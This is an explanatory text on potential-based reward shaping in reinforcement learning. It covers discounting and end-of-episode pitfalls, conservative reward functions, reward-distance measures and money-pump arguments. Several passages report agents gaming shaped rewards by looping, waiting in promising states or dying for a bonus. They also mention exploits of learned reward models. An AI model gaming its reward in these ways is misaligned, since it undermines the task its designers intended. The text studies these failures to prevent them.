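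Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners that go through the same experiences. One receives potential-based bonuses, and the other instead starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value for state s. When the learner without bonuses moves from s to s′, its new estimate includes γΦ(s′) and its old one includes Φ(s). The difference between them therefore includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the bonus the other learner receives. Both tables change by the same amount at every step, so they always differ by exactly Φ(s).

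The delivery robot's first move, from Start to Middle, is an example of this. With shaping and a table of zeros, the robot receives a bonus of 0.95, so the gap is 0.95. Without shaping, the robot receives no reward, but the table starts with a value of 1 for Middle, so the gap is 0.95 × 1, which is also 0.95.

Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Examples include always taking the action with the highest value, or doing so most of the time and choosing at random otherwise. Under these rules, the two learners also behave identically. A potential is therefore equivalent to a first guess about how good each state is, and experience corrects a wrong guess. A robot that expects something good at Middle but keeps returning without finding it will gradually lower its estimate and try something else.

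Wiewiora concluded that a designer whose agent stores its values in a table could set the starting values instead of changing the rewards. If the starting values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once, whereas high starting values keep this time polynomial in deterministic environments. Because of the equivalence, a poor potential can cause the same delay. Bahrpeyma adds that the equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks or to every learning rule, and most current systems do not use tables.

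### Leaving out the discount factor

The γ in the formula is easy to forget, but without it the rewards around a loop may not cancel. The plain differences, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), add up to 0 around any loop, but the agent maximizes a discounted sum, which gives the loop's gains and losses different weights.

The delivery robot now earns 1 for moving to Middle and −1 for going back. With γ = 0.95, a lap is worth 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. If the robot can also stand still, it does better by going to Middle and staying there, since it then earns the 1 without the −1.

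| Behavior from Start | Task reward only | With γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | With Φ(s′) − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop forever | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Go to Middle and wait | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Deliver the parcel at once | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.80 |

Delivering the parcel is still the best choice here because its reward is large. If the reward for delivery were 0.5 instead of 5, delivering would be worth about 0.53 under the plain difference, and the robot would wait at Middle forever.

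Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, derive what the plain difference rewards in general. Each state after the first contributes to the return twice. Its potential counts positively when the agent arrives, with weight γ^(t−1), and negatively when the agent takes its next step, with weight γ^t. What remains is (1 − γ)γ^(t−1)Φ(s_t), so the whole return is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

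Apart from the constant at the front, this rewards the agent for being in states with a high potential. A designer who meant to reward progress has ended up rewarding the agent at every step for progress it has already made. Tan and colleagues call this a "semantic trap" because the agent does best by reaching a promising state and staying there.

The trap is worst when the last part of a task is risky. Suppose a robot has completed 90 percent of an assembly, and its final move succeeds with probability q and otherwise permanently ruins the work. If the plain difference in potential is its only reward, the final move earns 0.1 or loses 0.9, which averages q − 0.9, and waiting earns 0. The robot should then try only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. Now suppose the robot receives the correct bonus plus a reward of 1 for completion, and the potential is 0 after either outcome. The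 final move is still worth q − 0.9 on average, but waiting loses (1 − γ) × 0.9 at every step. Over an endless wait, these losses add up to a discounted total of 0.9, so trying is better whenever q is above 0.

In *Robo-Dopamine*, the potential comes from a model that estimates how much of a task a robot has completed, using camera images from several angles. Tan and colleagues trained it on more than 3,400 hours of video. The robot's reward is the correct bonus plus 1 when the estimated progress reaches at least 95 percent. The system averaged 85.0 percent success on three real-world tasks. When the researchers removed the policy-invariant shaping, success fell to 41.3 percent, and the robots stagnated in states that were good enough, as the derivation predicts. However, the completion reward depends on the same model's estimate, so the theorem preserves the policies that are best according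 to the model, even if they don't actually assemble the parts.

In ten simulated tasks, Tan and colleagues also compared the full system with training on a completion reward alone. The final success rates were nearly equal, at 81.0 and 79.9 percent, but the system with shaping needed 395 trial runs instead of 560 to get most of the way to its final rate. Designers would hope for this result from a bonus that changes the speed of learning without changing the task.

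The plain difference in potential is correct when γ = 1, and language models are often trained without discounting. *TACO* (2026), a paper on teaching models to use tools, sets γ to 1 and rewards the change in an estimated outcome score between two points in the model's work. It uses the theorem only to justify the form of the reward, because the training method normalizes rewards across groups of attempts instead of giving an exact bonus at each step, and the score only approximates the value of a state. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, claims no policy invariance for them because they lack the discount correction and can include extra terms such as penalties for stagnation.

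### Potentials at the end of an episode

Even with the right formula, the bonuses can change which policy is best when training is split into episodes. Most training is, with each episode ending when the agent reaches a goal, fails or runs out of time. If an episode ends after N steps, the bonuses add up to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent's actions affect where and when the episode ends, so they also affect the term γ^N Φ(s_N).

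*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) demonstrates this with an agent one step away from two end states. The first gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives a task reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The agent's current state has a potential of 0. With shaping, the agent earns 100 + 10γ for reaching the first and 1,000γ for reaching the second, so it prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though the second gives no task reward.

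The solution is to set the potential to 0 in whatever state an episode ends. The last bonus then cancels the potential the agent has built up, and the total is −Φ(s₀) again. A state's potential is 0 only in episodes that end there and keeps its usual value in others. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the last bonus to 0 instead, but the problem remains because the total then includes the potential of the state just before the end.

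The original proof avoided the issue by assuming that the task either never ends or has a single end state. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) give a more general condition in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. The optimal policies stay the same if, at every step t, the expected value of γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t does not depend on the agent's action at that step. Here Φ_t is the potential at step t and Φ_N is the potential at the end. When Φ_t depends only on the state, setting Φ_N to 0 is one way to meet this condition. Potentials that depend on the agent's action need more care. According to Forbes and colleagues, one published method used such potentials to convert any bonus into one meant to preserve optimal policies, but other researchers later proved that the method does not always do so.

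Adding a constant c to every reward causes a related problem in tasks that end. In a task that never ends, it is harmless because, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, it is the same as using the potential c/(γ − 1) in every state. In a task with end states, the potential must be 0 in those states, so the constant no longer matches a valid potential. A small reward for every step can therefore teach an agent to avoid finishing, and a small penalty can teach it to finish in any way it can.

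Time limits are easy to overlook because a deadline can turn any state into an end state. Without discounting, a delivery robot standing at Middle when its time runs out keeps a bonus of 1 unless the designer sets the potential there to 0. With discounting and a distant deadline, the leftover bonus is small. At γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, it is at most 4 percent of the largest potential.

### The same distance signal in two forms

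Khabibullaev and Dandekar used those settings in their grid experiments. They registered the conditions, measurements and statistical tests in advance and did 160 training runs, ten for each combination of reward, task and field of view. In one task, SimpleCrossing, a wall with a single opening separates the agent from its goal. In the other, LavaCrossing, the barrier is a line of lava, and stepping into it ends the episode with no task reward. The agent sees only a square of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells and has no memory. Each run used PPO, a standard training method, for 3 million steps, and only the reward differed between conditions.

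The 20 runs in which no agent learned the task used a one-sided bonus:

max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

The potential is the straight-line distance to the goal, with a minus sign and scaled so that it is −1 at the start. Around any loop, the rises in potential equal the falls. The one-sided bonus counts only the rises, so a lap earns half of the total movement up and down:

½ (|ΔΦ₁| + |ΔΦ₂| + … + |ΔΦ_L|)

Here ΔΦ₁ is the change in potential on the first step, and so on. This sum is positive for every loop on which the potential changes, so the designer has attached a reward to almost every loop in the environment rather than accidentally making one profitable.

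The agents learned to loop. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the trained agents on new maps, and the agents revisited at least one state in 100 percent of episodes in one task and 99.7 percent in the other. An agent that ran out of time collected 11.0 to 11.5 in undiscounted bonuses, while the task reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

When the researchers gave the same distance signal in potential-based form, with the same field of view, all ten agents learned SimpleCrossing and seven of ten learned LavaCrossing. Agents now collected only 2.05 to 2.50 in bonuses in an episode that ran out of time. Both groups received the same information about distance and differed only in whether they lost reward for moving away.

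The theorem does not strictly cover these agents, because it applies to policies that depend on the full state, and the agents saw only part of the grid. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the guarantee still holds. The bonuses telescope on every path, whatever the agent can see. Shaping therefore changes the comparison between any two policies only by the small leftover at the time limit.

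### An unchanged optimum and unchanged learning

The runs with the potential-based bonus avoided the loops but did no better than runs with no bonus. Without shaping, all ten agents learned SimpleCrossing and nine of ten learned LavaCrossing. The theorem guarantees that a policy that is optimal with shaping is also optimal without it. Whether shaping makes the task easier to learn is a separate question, as Bahrpeyma notes, and the theorem does not answer it. The theorem describes which policies have the highest return, but an agent in training has to find one of them with limited experience, reacting to individual rewards along the way.

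The effect of shaping depends heavily on the potential. A potential based on straight-line distance leads the agent towards the barrier, while one based on the shortest open path leads it through the gap. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured learning by the average success rate over all of training. On LavaCrossing with the larger view, it was 0.84 with the shortest-path potential, 0.56 without shaping and 0.45 with the straight-line potential. The shortest-path potential also did best with the smaller view. The difference between the straight-line potential and no shaping was too small to distinguish from chance on LavaCrossing, but the straight-line potential slowed learning on SimpleCrossing with the smaller view.

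Even an ideal potential can fail. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, because the total reward is then exactly 0 for every optimal action and negative for every other one. Müller and Kudenko gave this potential to Q-learning agents in a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the starting values in their tables. With starting values of 1 or −1, the agents did not learn the route within 100,000 steps. With a starting value of 0, they improved quickly but took a long time to become reliable, and a starting value of 0.01 fixed this. If the table starts at −1, even a mediocre action with a reward slightly below 0 gets a higher value than any untried action, so the agent keeps repeating it. If the table starts at 1, every action at first turns out worse than its starting value, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps several times.

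The guarantee depends on the factor γ, but γ can also make the rewards for single steps misleading. With a positive potential, a step earns a positive bonus only if it raises the potential by more than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, that is about 0.005. A robot that makes progress in smaller steps receives a penalty for each of them. The penalties do not change which policy is best, but they can discourage the right moves early in training. Müller and Kudenko recommend adding a constant to the potential of every state except the end states. This does not change the optimal policies, and it shifts the bonus by the same amount for every step that does not reach an end state. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, only two of the constants they tried led to agents that solved the task reliably.

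Setting the potential to 0 at the end of an episode can reward an agent for dying. In the grid worlds of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, the potential is negative everywhere else, and lava is an end state, so stepping into it raises the potential to 0 and earns a bonus. Halfway to the goal, with the straight-line potential, that bonus is about 0.5, while the best ordinary step earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal bring the same total bonus, so the task reward still makes the goal the better ending, but an untrained agent has not yet learned this. During the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5 percent of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9 percent with the shortest-path potential and 53.3 percent with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7, 43.0 and 58.2 percent. In simulation these deaths only waste time, but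 a physical robot that learned this way could be damaged long before it converged on the safe policy, which the theorem shows is still optimal.

Müller and Kudenko found another case where the rule at the end of an episode misled agents in training. In one set of grid experiments, each step had a reward of −1, and the constant that best suited the other steps made the potentials strongly negative. Agents then earned a large bonus for reaching any end state, including one where the time limit had happened to cut an episode off. Some agents kept returning to such a state and did not find the goal within the training time.

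Potential-based shaping does not even guarantee that agents in training will stay out of loops. On SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, 3 of the 10 agents that Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, although all 10 agents without shaping did. The failed agents looped in every test episode. One possible cause is visible in the formula, which can be rewritten as

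F(s, s′) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

When potentials are negative, the last part is a small positive bonus at every step, even for turning on the spot. The bonus is larger the farther the agent is from the goal, and it adds up over 324 steps. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time had a total undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for episodes that reached the goal. The discounted return was still higher for reaching the goal, but PPO learns from single rewards and sums over short stretches, and the training software also rescaled the rewards.

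To test this explanation, the researchers added 1 to the potential of every state except the end states, which turned the small bonus for each step into a small cost. Two of ten agents still never learned, and loops were no less common overall. With so few runs, the experiment cannot show whether the shift helped slightly, but it shows that the bonus for each step is not the whole cause. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other explanations, which they have not tested: an agent with a small view may be unable to estimate values that depend on its position in the whole grid, or the rescaling may have distorted the bonuses.

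## Conservative reward functions and path independence

Potential-based bonuses are analogous to conservative forces in physics. Gravity is conservative because the energy needed to move an object against it depends only on where the object starts and ends. Lifting a suitcase from the floor to a shelf takes the same energy against gravity whether it goes straight up or by way of a table, and carrying it around the room and back to the floor takes none overall. Friction is not conservative, because dragging the suitcase along a longer route takes more energy.

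A reward function is conservative if the total reward between two states does not depend on the path taken. In machine learning, "conservative" more often means cautious, as when a designer gives low reward estimates to situations with little data so that the agent avoids them. Neither property implies the other, since a cautious reward model can still let an agent gain reward by repeating a loop that the data cover well, and path-independent rewards can still be far too high.

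### Two definitions

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works out the analogy with physics in detail. It describes an environment by a transition graph, which consists of the states, the actions, the allowed transitions and the discount factor γ. The graph rules out some transitions but does not give the probabilities of the rest, and the real environment may rule out others. For example, a designer may know that a robot can move only between neighboring squares of a building, but not where the walls are. Every state has at least one transition out, so a path can always continue. A state that ends the task leads back to itself.

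On this graph, the potential-based bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is the discounted gradient of Φ. The discounted line integral of a reward function along a path is the sum of its rewards with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which is the return under another name. Jenner and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, so that this sum is finite even on an endless path. They then give two definitions:

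- A reward function is conservative if any two infinite paths from the same state have the same return.
- It is finitely conservative if any two finite paths with the same start, end and length have the same return.

The finite paths must have the same length because discounting makes the return depend on when rewards arrive. Without this condition, almost no reward function would be conservative.

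Every conservative reward function is finitely conservative. If two finite paths have the same start, end and length, we can add the same infinite continuation to both. The complete paths have equal returns, and the continuation contributes the same amount to each, so the finite paths must have equal returns.

The reverse is false, as Jenner and colleagues show with an agent that starts at 0 on the number line and can only move away from 0, one step at a time. No two different finite paths connect the same two numbers, so every reward function is finitely conservative. But suppose each step right earns 1 and each step left earns 0. With γ = 0.9, going right forever is worth 10 and going left forever is worth 0.

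This reward is even the gradient of a potential. If Φ is 0 at 0 and at all negative numbers, then Φ(1) must be 1.11, Φ(2) must be 2.35, and Φ(50) must be about 1,930. The bonuses telescope, but the last term, γ^T Φ(s_T), approaches 10 instead of 0 because the potential grows as fast as the discount shrinks it. A potential therefore guarantees path independence on endless paths only if it is bounded.

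Finite environments can have a similar problem. Suppose Start leads to two rooms, the agent can never leave the room it enters, and each step earns 1 in one room and 0 in the other. No two different finite paths share an end, so the reward is finitely conservative even though the choice of room matters. Jenner and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if, for example, some state leads back to itself and the agent can reach every other state from that state within a fixed number of steps.

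### From path independence to a potential

A reward function is conservative exactly when it is the gradient of a bounded potential Φ. Telescoping proves that every such gradient is conservative, since the total along any endless path from s is −Φ(s), which depends only on s.

For the other direction, suppose that a reward function is conservative. Every endless path from s then has the same return, so let Φ(s) be that return with a minus sign. Now take any transition from s to s′ and continue from s′ forever. The return from s is the reward for the transition plus γ times the return from s′:

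−Φ(s) = r(s, s′) − γΦ(s′)

Rearranging gives r(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The potential Φ is bounded because no return can exceed the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. A designer who wants a path-independent bonus must therefore use potential-based shaping.

Jenner and colleagues also strengthen the 1999 theorem, which showed that potential-based shaping is the only safe bonus when the designer knows nothing about the environment. Designers usually know something about it. For example, they may know that a robot cannot jump from one end of a building to the other, so a bonus that causes trouble only when such jumps are possible would be harmless.

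The stronger theorem requires only that the graph have "distinguishing actions". This means that if a state can lead to two different states, the graph allows one action to lead to the first and a different action to the second, so the agent may be able to choose between them. Under this condition, only a conservative bonus preserves the optimal policies for every task reward in every environment that fits the graph.

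The proof starts from a task reward of 0 everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, so every policy must still be optimal after the designer adds the bonus. For any two endless paths from the same state, the distinguishing actions ensure that some environment that fits the graph lets the agent follow either path with certainty. Both choices must be optimal, so the agent must collect the same total bonus on either path, which makes the bonus conservative by definition.

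The theorem does not apply if the agent has no choice. Suppose an agent can only pull a lever, which sometimes leads to a red room and sometimes to a blue one. If everything after the red room is the same as after the blue one, a bonus for the red room is not conservative, but it is harmless because there is only one policy.

### Checking small detours

Comparing all endless paths is impossible, so Jenner and colleagues give a local test. A diamond is a pair of two-step paths with the same start and the same end. If one path goes from s to t through u and the other goes through v, the curl of the reward on that diamond is the difference between their returns:

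[r(s, u) + γr(u, t)] − [r(s, v) + γr(v, t)]

A conservative reward has zero curl on every diamond. The converse holds if the graph is diamond-complete, meaning that after any two transitions from the same state, the agent can reach a common state with one more step from each. The proof fills the area between two infinite paths with diamonds. The discounted curls of these diamonds add up to the difference between the two returns, apart from a term at the far edge. This term vanishes because the number of diamonds along the edge grows linearly with distance, while discounting shrinks their weight much faster.

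Any graph in which every move can be reversed is diamond-complete, because the agent can step to either neighbor and back. But in such a graph, the curl can be zero everywhere even when a loop earns reward. For example, suppose six rooms surround a courtyard, and each clockwise move earns 1 while each counterclockwise move earns −1. The only diamonds are trips to a neighboring room and back. Without discounting, each of these trips earns 0, so the curl is zero everywhere, but a clockwise lap earns 6. The courtyard acts as a hole that no diamond covers, and the same kind of hole makes the corresponding test in ordinary calculus fail.

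With γ = 0.99, the theorem holds again, but by a small margin. A trip that starts clockwise is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and one that starts counterclockwise is worth −0.01, so the curl is 0.02, while going clockwise forever is worth 100. Someone checking a slightly noisy reward on these diamonds could easily mistake 0.02 for zero.

### Separating the loop profit

Most reward functions are only partly conservative. To separate the conservative part from the rest, Jenner and colleagues define the divergence of a reward function at a state. If all states and transitions have equal weight, the divergence is the total reward on transitions out of the state minus γ times the total reward on transitions into it. They prove that every reward function on a finite graph can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a gradient and a reward function with zero divergence at every state. The part with zero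 divergence can be called the circulating part.

Without discounting, this isolates the reward gained from loops. Suppose an agent can only move from A to B to C and back to A, with rewards of 4, 1 and 1 for the three moves. The potentials 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C give the gradient part.

| Move | Reward | Gradient part | Circulating part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B to C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
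| C to A | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| One lap | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The circulating part has zero divergence because the flow into each state is 2 and the flow out is also 2. It accounts for the entire reward of 6 per lap. The gradient part gives some moves more reward than others, but its contributions sum to zero over a lap.

With discounting, a lap of L steps from s₀ earns (γ^L − 1)Φ(s₀) from a pure gradient, which is usually not zero. On this triangle with γ = 0.9, potentials of about −21.07 for A, −18.97 for B and −19.96 for C reproduce the rewards 4, 1 and 1 exactly, so the reward is now entirely a gradient and its circulating part is zero. A lap from A still earns 4 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 5.71, which equals (0.9³ − 1) × (−21.07). The reward counts as conservative because only one endless path leads out of each state, so the agent has no choices to make.

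If the agent can also wait at A for a reward of 0, the circulating part reappears, with values of about 0.58, 0.52 and 0.47 for the three moves and −1.58 for each step of waiting. The gradient part totals 4.27 for both a lap and three steps of waiting. The circulating part totals 1.44 for the lap and −4.27 for the waiting, a difference of 5.71. With discounting, then, the circulating part contains only some of the reward from a loop, but all of the advantage of looping over waiting.

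### Why the whole reward cannot be conservative

Making the entire reward function conservative to prevent reward farming would leave the agent with no task if γ is below 1 and there is no time limit. Every endless path from a state s would have the return −Φ(s), so every policy would be equally good, whether the agent delivered the parcel, shuttled back and forth or stood still. Jenner and colleagues use this equality to prove that a conservative bonus is harmless.

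The condition is therefore suitable for a bonus added to a task reward but not for the sum of the two. This makes it hard to apply to learned rewards, because a single neural network often computes the whole reward and there is no separate bonus to constrain. Subtracting the circulating part of such a network's reward would remove the task along with the mistakes, since the circulating part contains both.

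Subtracting the circulating part can remove the agent's reason to do its task, even when that part is small. Suppose the delivery robot earns 5 for delivering the parcel and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.95, equal weights for all transitions, and a goal state that leads back to itself. No entry of the circulating part is larger in size than 0.17. After the designer subtracts it, delivery still earns 4.99, but each later step at the goal earns −0.17, and each move between Start and Middle earns about 0.09. From Middle, delivering the parcel and shuttling between Start and Middle forever are now both worth 1.78, so the robot no longer has any reason to deliver.

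Indifference depends on discounting and endless paths. In a training episode with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the potential differences add up to Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), so this total ranks policies by where they end up. Chen and colleagues built their reward for visual agents this way. Among rewards that depend only on the measured progress before and after a step, they call a reward loop-neutral if it adds up to 0 whenever progress returns to its starting level. They prove that the loop-neutral rewards are exactly those of the form h(new progress) − h(old progress).

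The proof uses three loops. Let F(x, y) be the reward when progress changes from x to y, and define h(x) as F(0, x). Staying at 0 must earn no reward, so h(0) = 0. Going from 0 to x and back must also earn no reward, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). Going from 0 to x, then to y and back to 0 gives h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0, so F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x), which is the required form.

In this system, h is the progress itself, and each error incurs a fixed penalty. The total reward reaches its maximum of 1 only if the agent completes every subgoal without an error. Policy invariance would require setting the potential to 0 at the end of the episode, but that would remove the task reward, which here is the potential left at the end.

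The error charges also show that a reward can prevent profitable loops without being path independent. The undiscounted test for positive loops only requires each reward to be at most Φ(s′) − Φ(s). A conservative reward must equal this difference, so it cannot include costs that depend on the route, such as fuel, time or mistakes.

### Comparing reward functions without their potentials

Separating out the gradient also helps when comparing two reward functions, because functions that differ only by a gradient have the same optimal policies. Training an agent on each and comparing the results is slow and sometimes unsafe, so researchers have developed measures that discard the potential-based part of each function and compare what is left.

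EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this by averaging. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give its formula. Let A be a random action, and let S and S′ be random states drawn from the same distribution. EPIC replaces the reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

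Suppose R includes a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and let m be the average potential. The average reward out of s′ then includes γm − Φ(s′). Adding γ times this average cancels the γΦ(s′) in the bonus, and subtracting the average reward out of s cancels the −Φ(s). The remaining potential terms contain only m, and the last average removes them. Any potential-based bonus therefore disappears, even when the potential is unknown.

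EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions and computes the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 if the adjusted rewards are perfectly correlated and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated. Multiplying either reward function by a positive number does not change the distance.

EPIC's weakness is that it averages over transitions between any two states. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 such transitions, but an agent that can only step to neighboring squares makes fewer than 400 of them. The rest may have no meaningful reward, and when they are missing from the data, the potentials no longer cancel properly. In an example with eight states, Nyanhongo and colleagues applied random potential-based bonuses to the same reward 1,000 times. EPIC should have given the same adjusted reward every time, and with complete data it did. When about 77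 percent of the transitions were missing, the results had a standard deviation of 7.36.

Nyanhongo and colleagues' own measure, SRRD, averages over transitions that tend to appear in the data. To do this, it uses separate groups for the states that follow s, those that follow s′, and those that follow the other states in the sample. These groups can have different average potentials, so SRRD adds four more reward terms to cancel them, with next states chosen so that any new potentials cancel in pairs. The researchers prove that the upper limit on SRRD's relative error from leftover potentials is a third of EPIC's, assuming that nearly all the missing transitions do not follow the environment's normal dynamics.

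Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the measures to identify which agent a reward function belonged to, by finding the most similar reward functions with known owners. On a grid with handwritten rewards, accuracy was 75.8 percent with SRRD, 69.3 percent with EPIC and 69.8 percent when comparing the raw rewards. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of environment and reward type. Its advantage was generally smaller when the rewards were learned from behavior. They suggest that learned rewards may contain distortions that are not potential-based, which none of these measures is designed to remove.

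Reward-distance measures are useful for studying reward farming because they ignore potential-based differences between rewards but register others. If a learned reward differs from the intended one only by a potential-based term, the distance is 0 and the agent has no new reason to loop. A larger distance shows that something else has changed, but it doesn't show whether the agent can now gain more reward by looping. The comparison also requires a trusted version of the intended reward, which designers who rely on learned rewards often do not have.

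### Could circulation be measured in a reward model?

Solving a system of linear equations gives the circulating part of a learned reward on a small graph. *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (Zhang, Tang and Lan, 2026) describes a method that could be adapted to larger environments. The method applies to temporal-difference errors, which are the gaps between an agent's estimate of a state's value and a new estimate based on the next reward and state. It trains a neural network to represent a potential whose differences match these errors as closely as possible, and treats the remainder as a sign of path dependence.

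In a test of the method on a ring of states, the mismatch fell to numerical zero when the rewards were exact potential differences, but stayed positive when the reward on one link was changed. Presumably the ring allowed more than one move from some states, because a potential can match any reward on a one-way ring with discounting, as it can on the triangle.

Zhang and colleagues did not apply the method to reward models, so what follows is an inference from their work. Their formula also puts the discount on the current state's potential instead of the next one's. To match potential-based shaping, a researcher would fit Φ to the learned reward r̂ by minimizing the average of

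[r̂(s, s′) − γΦ(s′) + Φ(s)]²

over a sample of transitions. The mismatch after the best fit would estimate the circulating part.

That estimate would be hard to interpret because the circulating part includes the task reward. In a test environment with a trusted task reward, the researcher could subtract that reward from r̂ first, so that the mismatch would come from the model's own errors. The size of the mismatch would still be a poor guide to the harm, because small rewards add up over many steps. For the delivery robot, a circulating part with no entry above 0.17 determined whether delivery was worthwhile. It would be more useful to search for the loop or policy that gains the most from the mismatch.

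A profitable loop that rarely appears in the sample of transitions hardly affects the average, but an agent trained on the reward model may find it and keep repeating it. The sample should therefore include transitions from agents already trained on the reward model. This would also catch some of the exploits that Ibarz and colleagues found with frozen reward models.

Researchers have found related kinds of circulation elsewhere in language model training. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found more cyclic disagreement in people's votes between pairs of models than chance would explain, and no single score per model can represent it. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, examined two common training methods, GRPO and MaxRL, which adjust each answer's reward relative to those of other answers to the same prompt. When rewards have several levels, such as whole numbers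 from 1 to 10, the resulting updates fail a curl condition, so they do not follow the gradient of any single objective. Neither result shows whether an agent can gain reward from a reward model by repeating its steps.

Defining a state is a further obstacle for language models. If the state is all the text so far, every new word creates a new state and no state recurs. As on the number line, only one path leads to each state, so without discounting, any reward equals the change in a potential defined as the total reward so far. The mismatch would be zero even if the model earned a reward each time it repeated the same sentence. A researcher would have to decide which texts count as the same state before looking for loops.

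## Money pumps and cyclic preferences

In decision theory, a money pump is a series of trades that works like a reward loop, except that the agent loses a little each time around. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 for the better option. It starts with A. A trader offers C in exchange for A and a payment of 1, and the agent accepts. The trader then offers B for C and another 1, and finally A for B and another 1. The agent now has A again but has paid 3. Its preferences have not changed, so the trader can repeat the same trades.

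*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) tells the story of Mr. S., whose department head offers him three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, but he prefers the lowest rank to the highest because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. The department head then charges him for one switch after another. Davidson and colleagues argue that a rational choice is one to which the chooser prefers no other option. Their main objection is that Mr. S. has no such choice, rather than that he loses money.

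Let p(x, y) be the most an agent would pay to exchange x for y, where p is negative if the agent would demand payment. A trader can pump the agent if p adds up to more than 0 around some loop of exchanges. This is the cycle sum with payments in place of rewards. By the theorem on positive loops, the agent is safe exactly when some function Φ gives every option a value and the agent never pays more than Φ(y) − Φ(x) to exchange x for y. No such function exists for Mr. S, so a trader can pump him.

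The arithmetic is not in dispute, but concluding that cyclic preferences are irrational takes further premises, which *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) sets out. One is that, for any preference, an agent that prefers C to A would still prefer C if it had to pay some amount for it, perhaps a tiny one. Without this premise, the agent could go around the cycle forever and never pay. For example, an agent that cared about money above everything else and used its other preferences only to break ties would never pay, but few preferences are like that.

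### Foresight

The simple pump works on an agent that judges each trade as if it were the last. An agent that knows the trader's plan can use backward induction, which means predicting its last choice first and using that prediction to make the choice before it. Suppose only the last trade costs money, and write A⁻ for A with 1 less unit of money. At the last trade, the agent would give up B for A⁻. Trading C for B one step earlier therefore amounts to trading C for A⁻, which the agent doesn't want. It accepts the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C without paying anything.

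Gustafsson's reply is a pump that asks for the money first. The agent has A, and the trader makes up to three offers:

1. The agent can pay 1 and keep A, which ends the trading.
2. If it refuses, it can exchange A for B at no cost, which also ends the trading.
3. If it refuses again, it can exchange A for C at no cost.

At the third offer, the agent would take C. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, so it would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A⁻ and B. The agent prefers A⁻, so it pays for something it could have kept for free by refusing every offer. The same design works for a cycle of any length. If small differences in money also leave the preferences unchanged, a longer series of offers can make the agent pay more than $1,000,000 at the start.

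Some philosophers distrust backward induction because it requires the agent to trust its later choices even after it has made a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that this worry does not apply if the recommended choice always ends the trading, as it does here. Suppose the agent could reach the third offer without making a mistake. It would still be rational, so it would take C, which means that refusing B was a mistake after all. Now suppose it could reach the second offer without a mistake. It would take B, so refusing to pay was a mistake. The only choice that is not a mistake is therefore to pay at once.

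### Sticking to a plan

An agent could instead decide at the start to refuse all three offers and stick to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Gustafsson excludes this with decision-tree separability, the premise that only the options an agent can still reach should affect whether a choice is rational. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post, objects that an agent that follows this premise has no memory, but an agent can remember the offers it refused and still ignore them when choosing. Still, the argument relies heavily on this premise, and critics reject it more often than any other.

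Gustafsson considers six ways an agent could be resolute and rejects them all as defenses of cyclic preferences. If the agent refuses C at the third offer while still preferring it, it acts against a preference that already accounts for everything it cares about. If it changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, it escapes the money pump, but only because its preferences are no longer cyclic. If it makes itself unable to accept later offers, it uses an option that the original problem did not include. It might also value keeping to its plan for its own sake, but Gustafsson considers that irrational once the reasons for the plan are gone.

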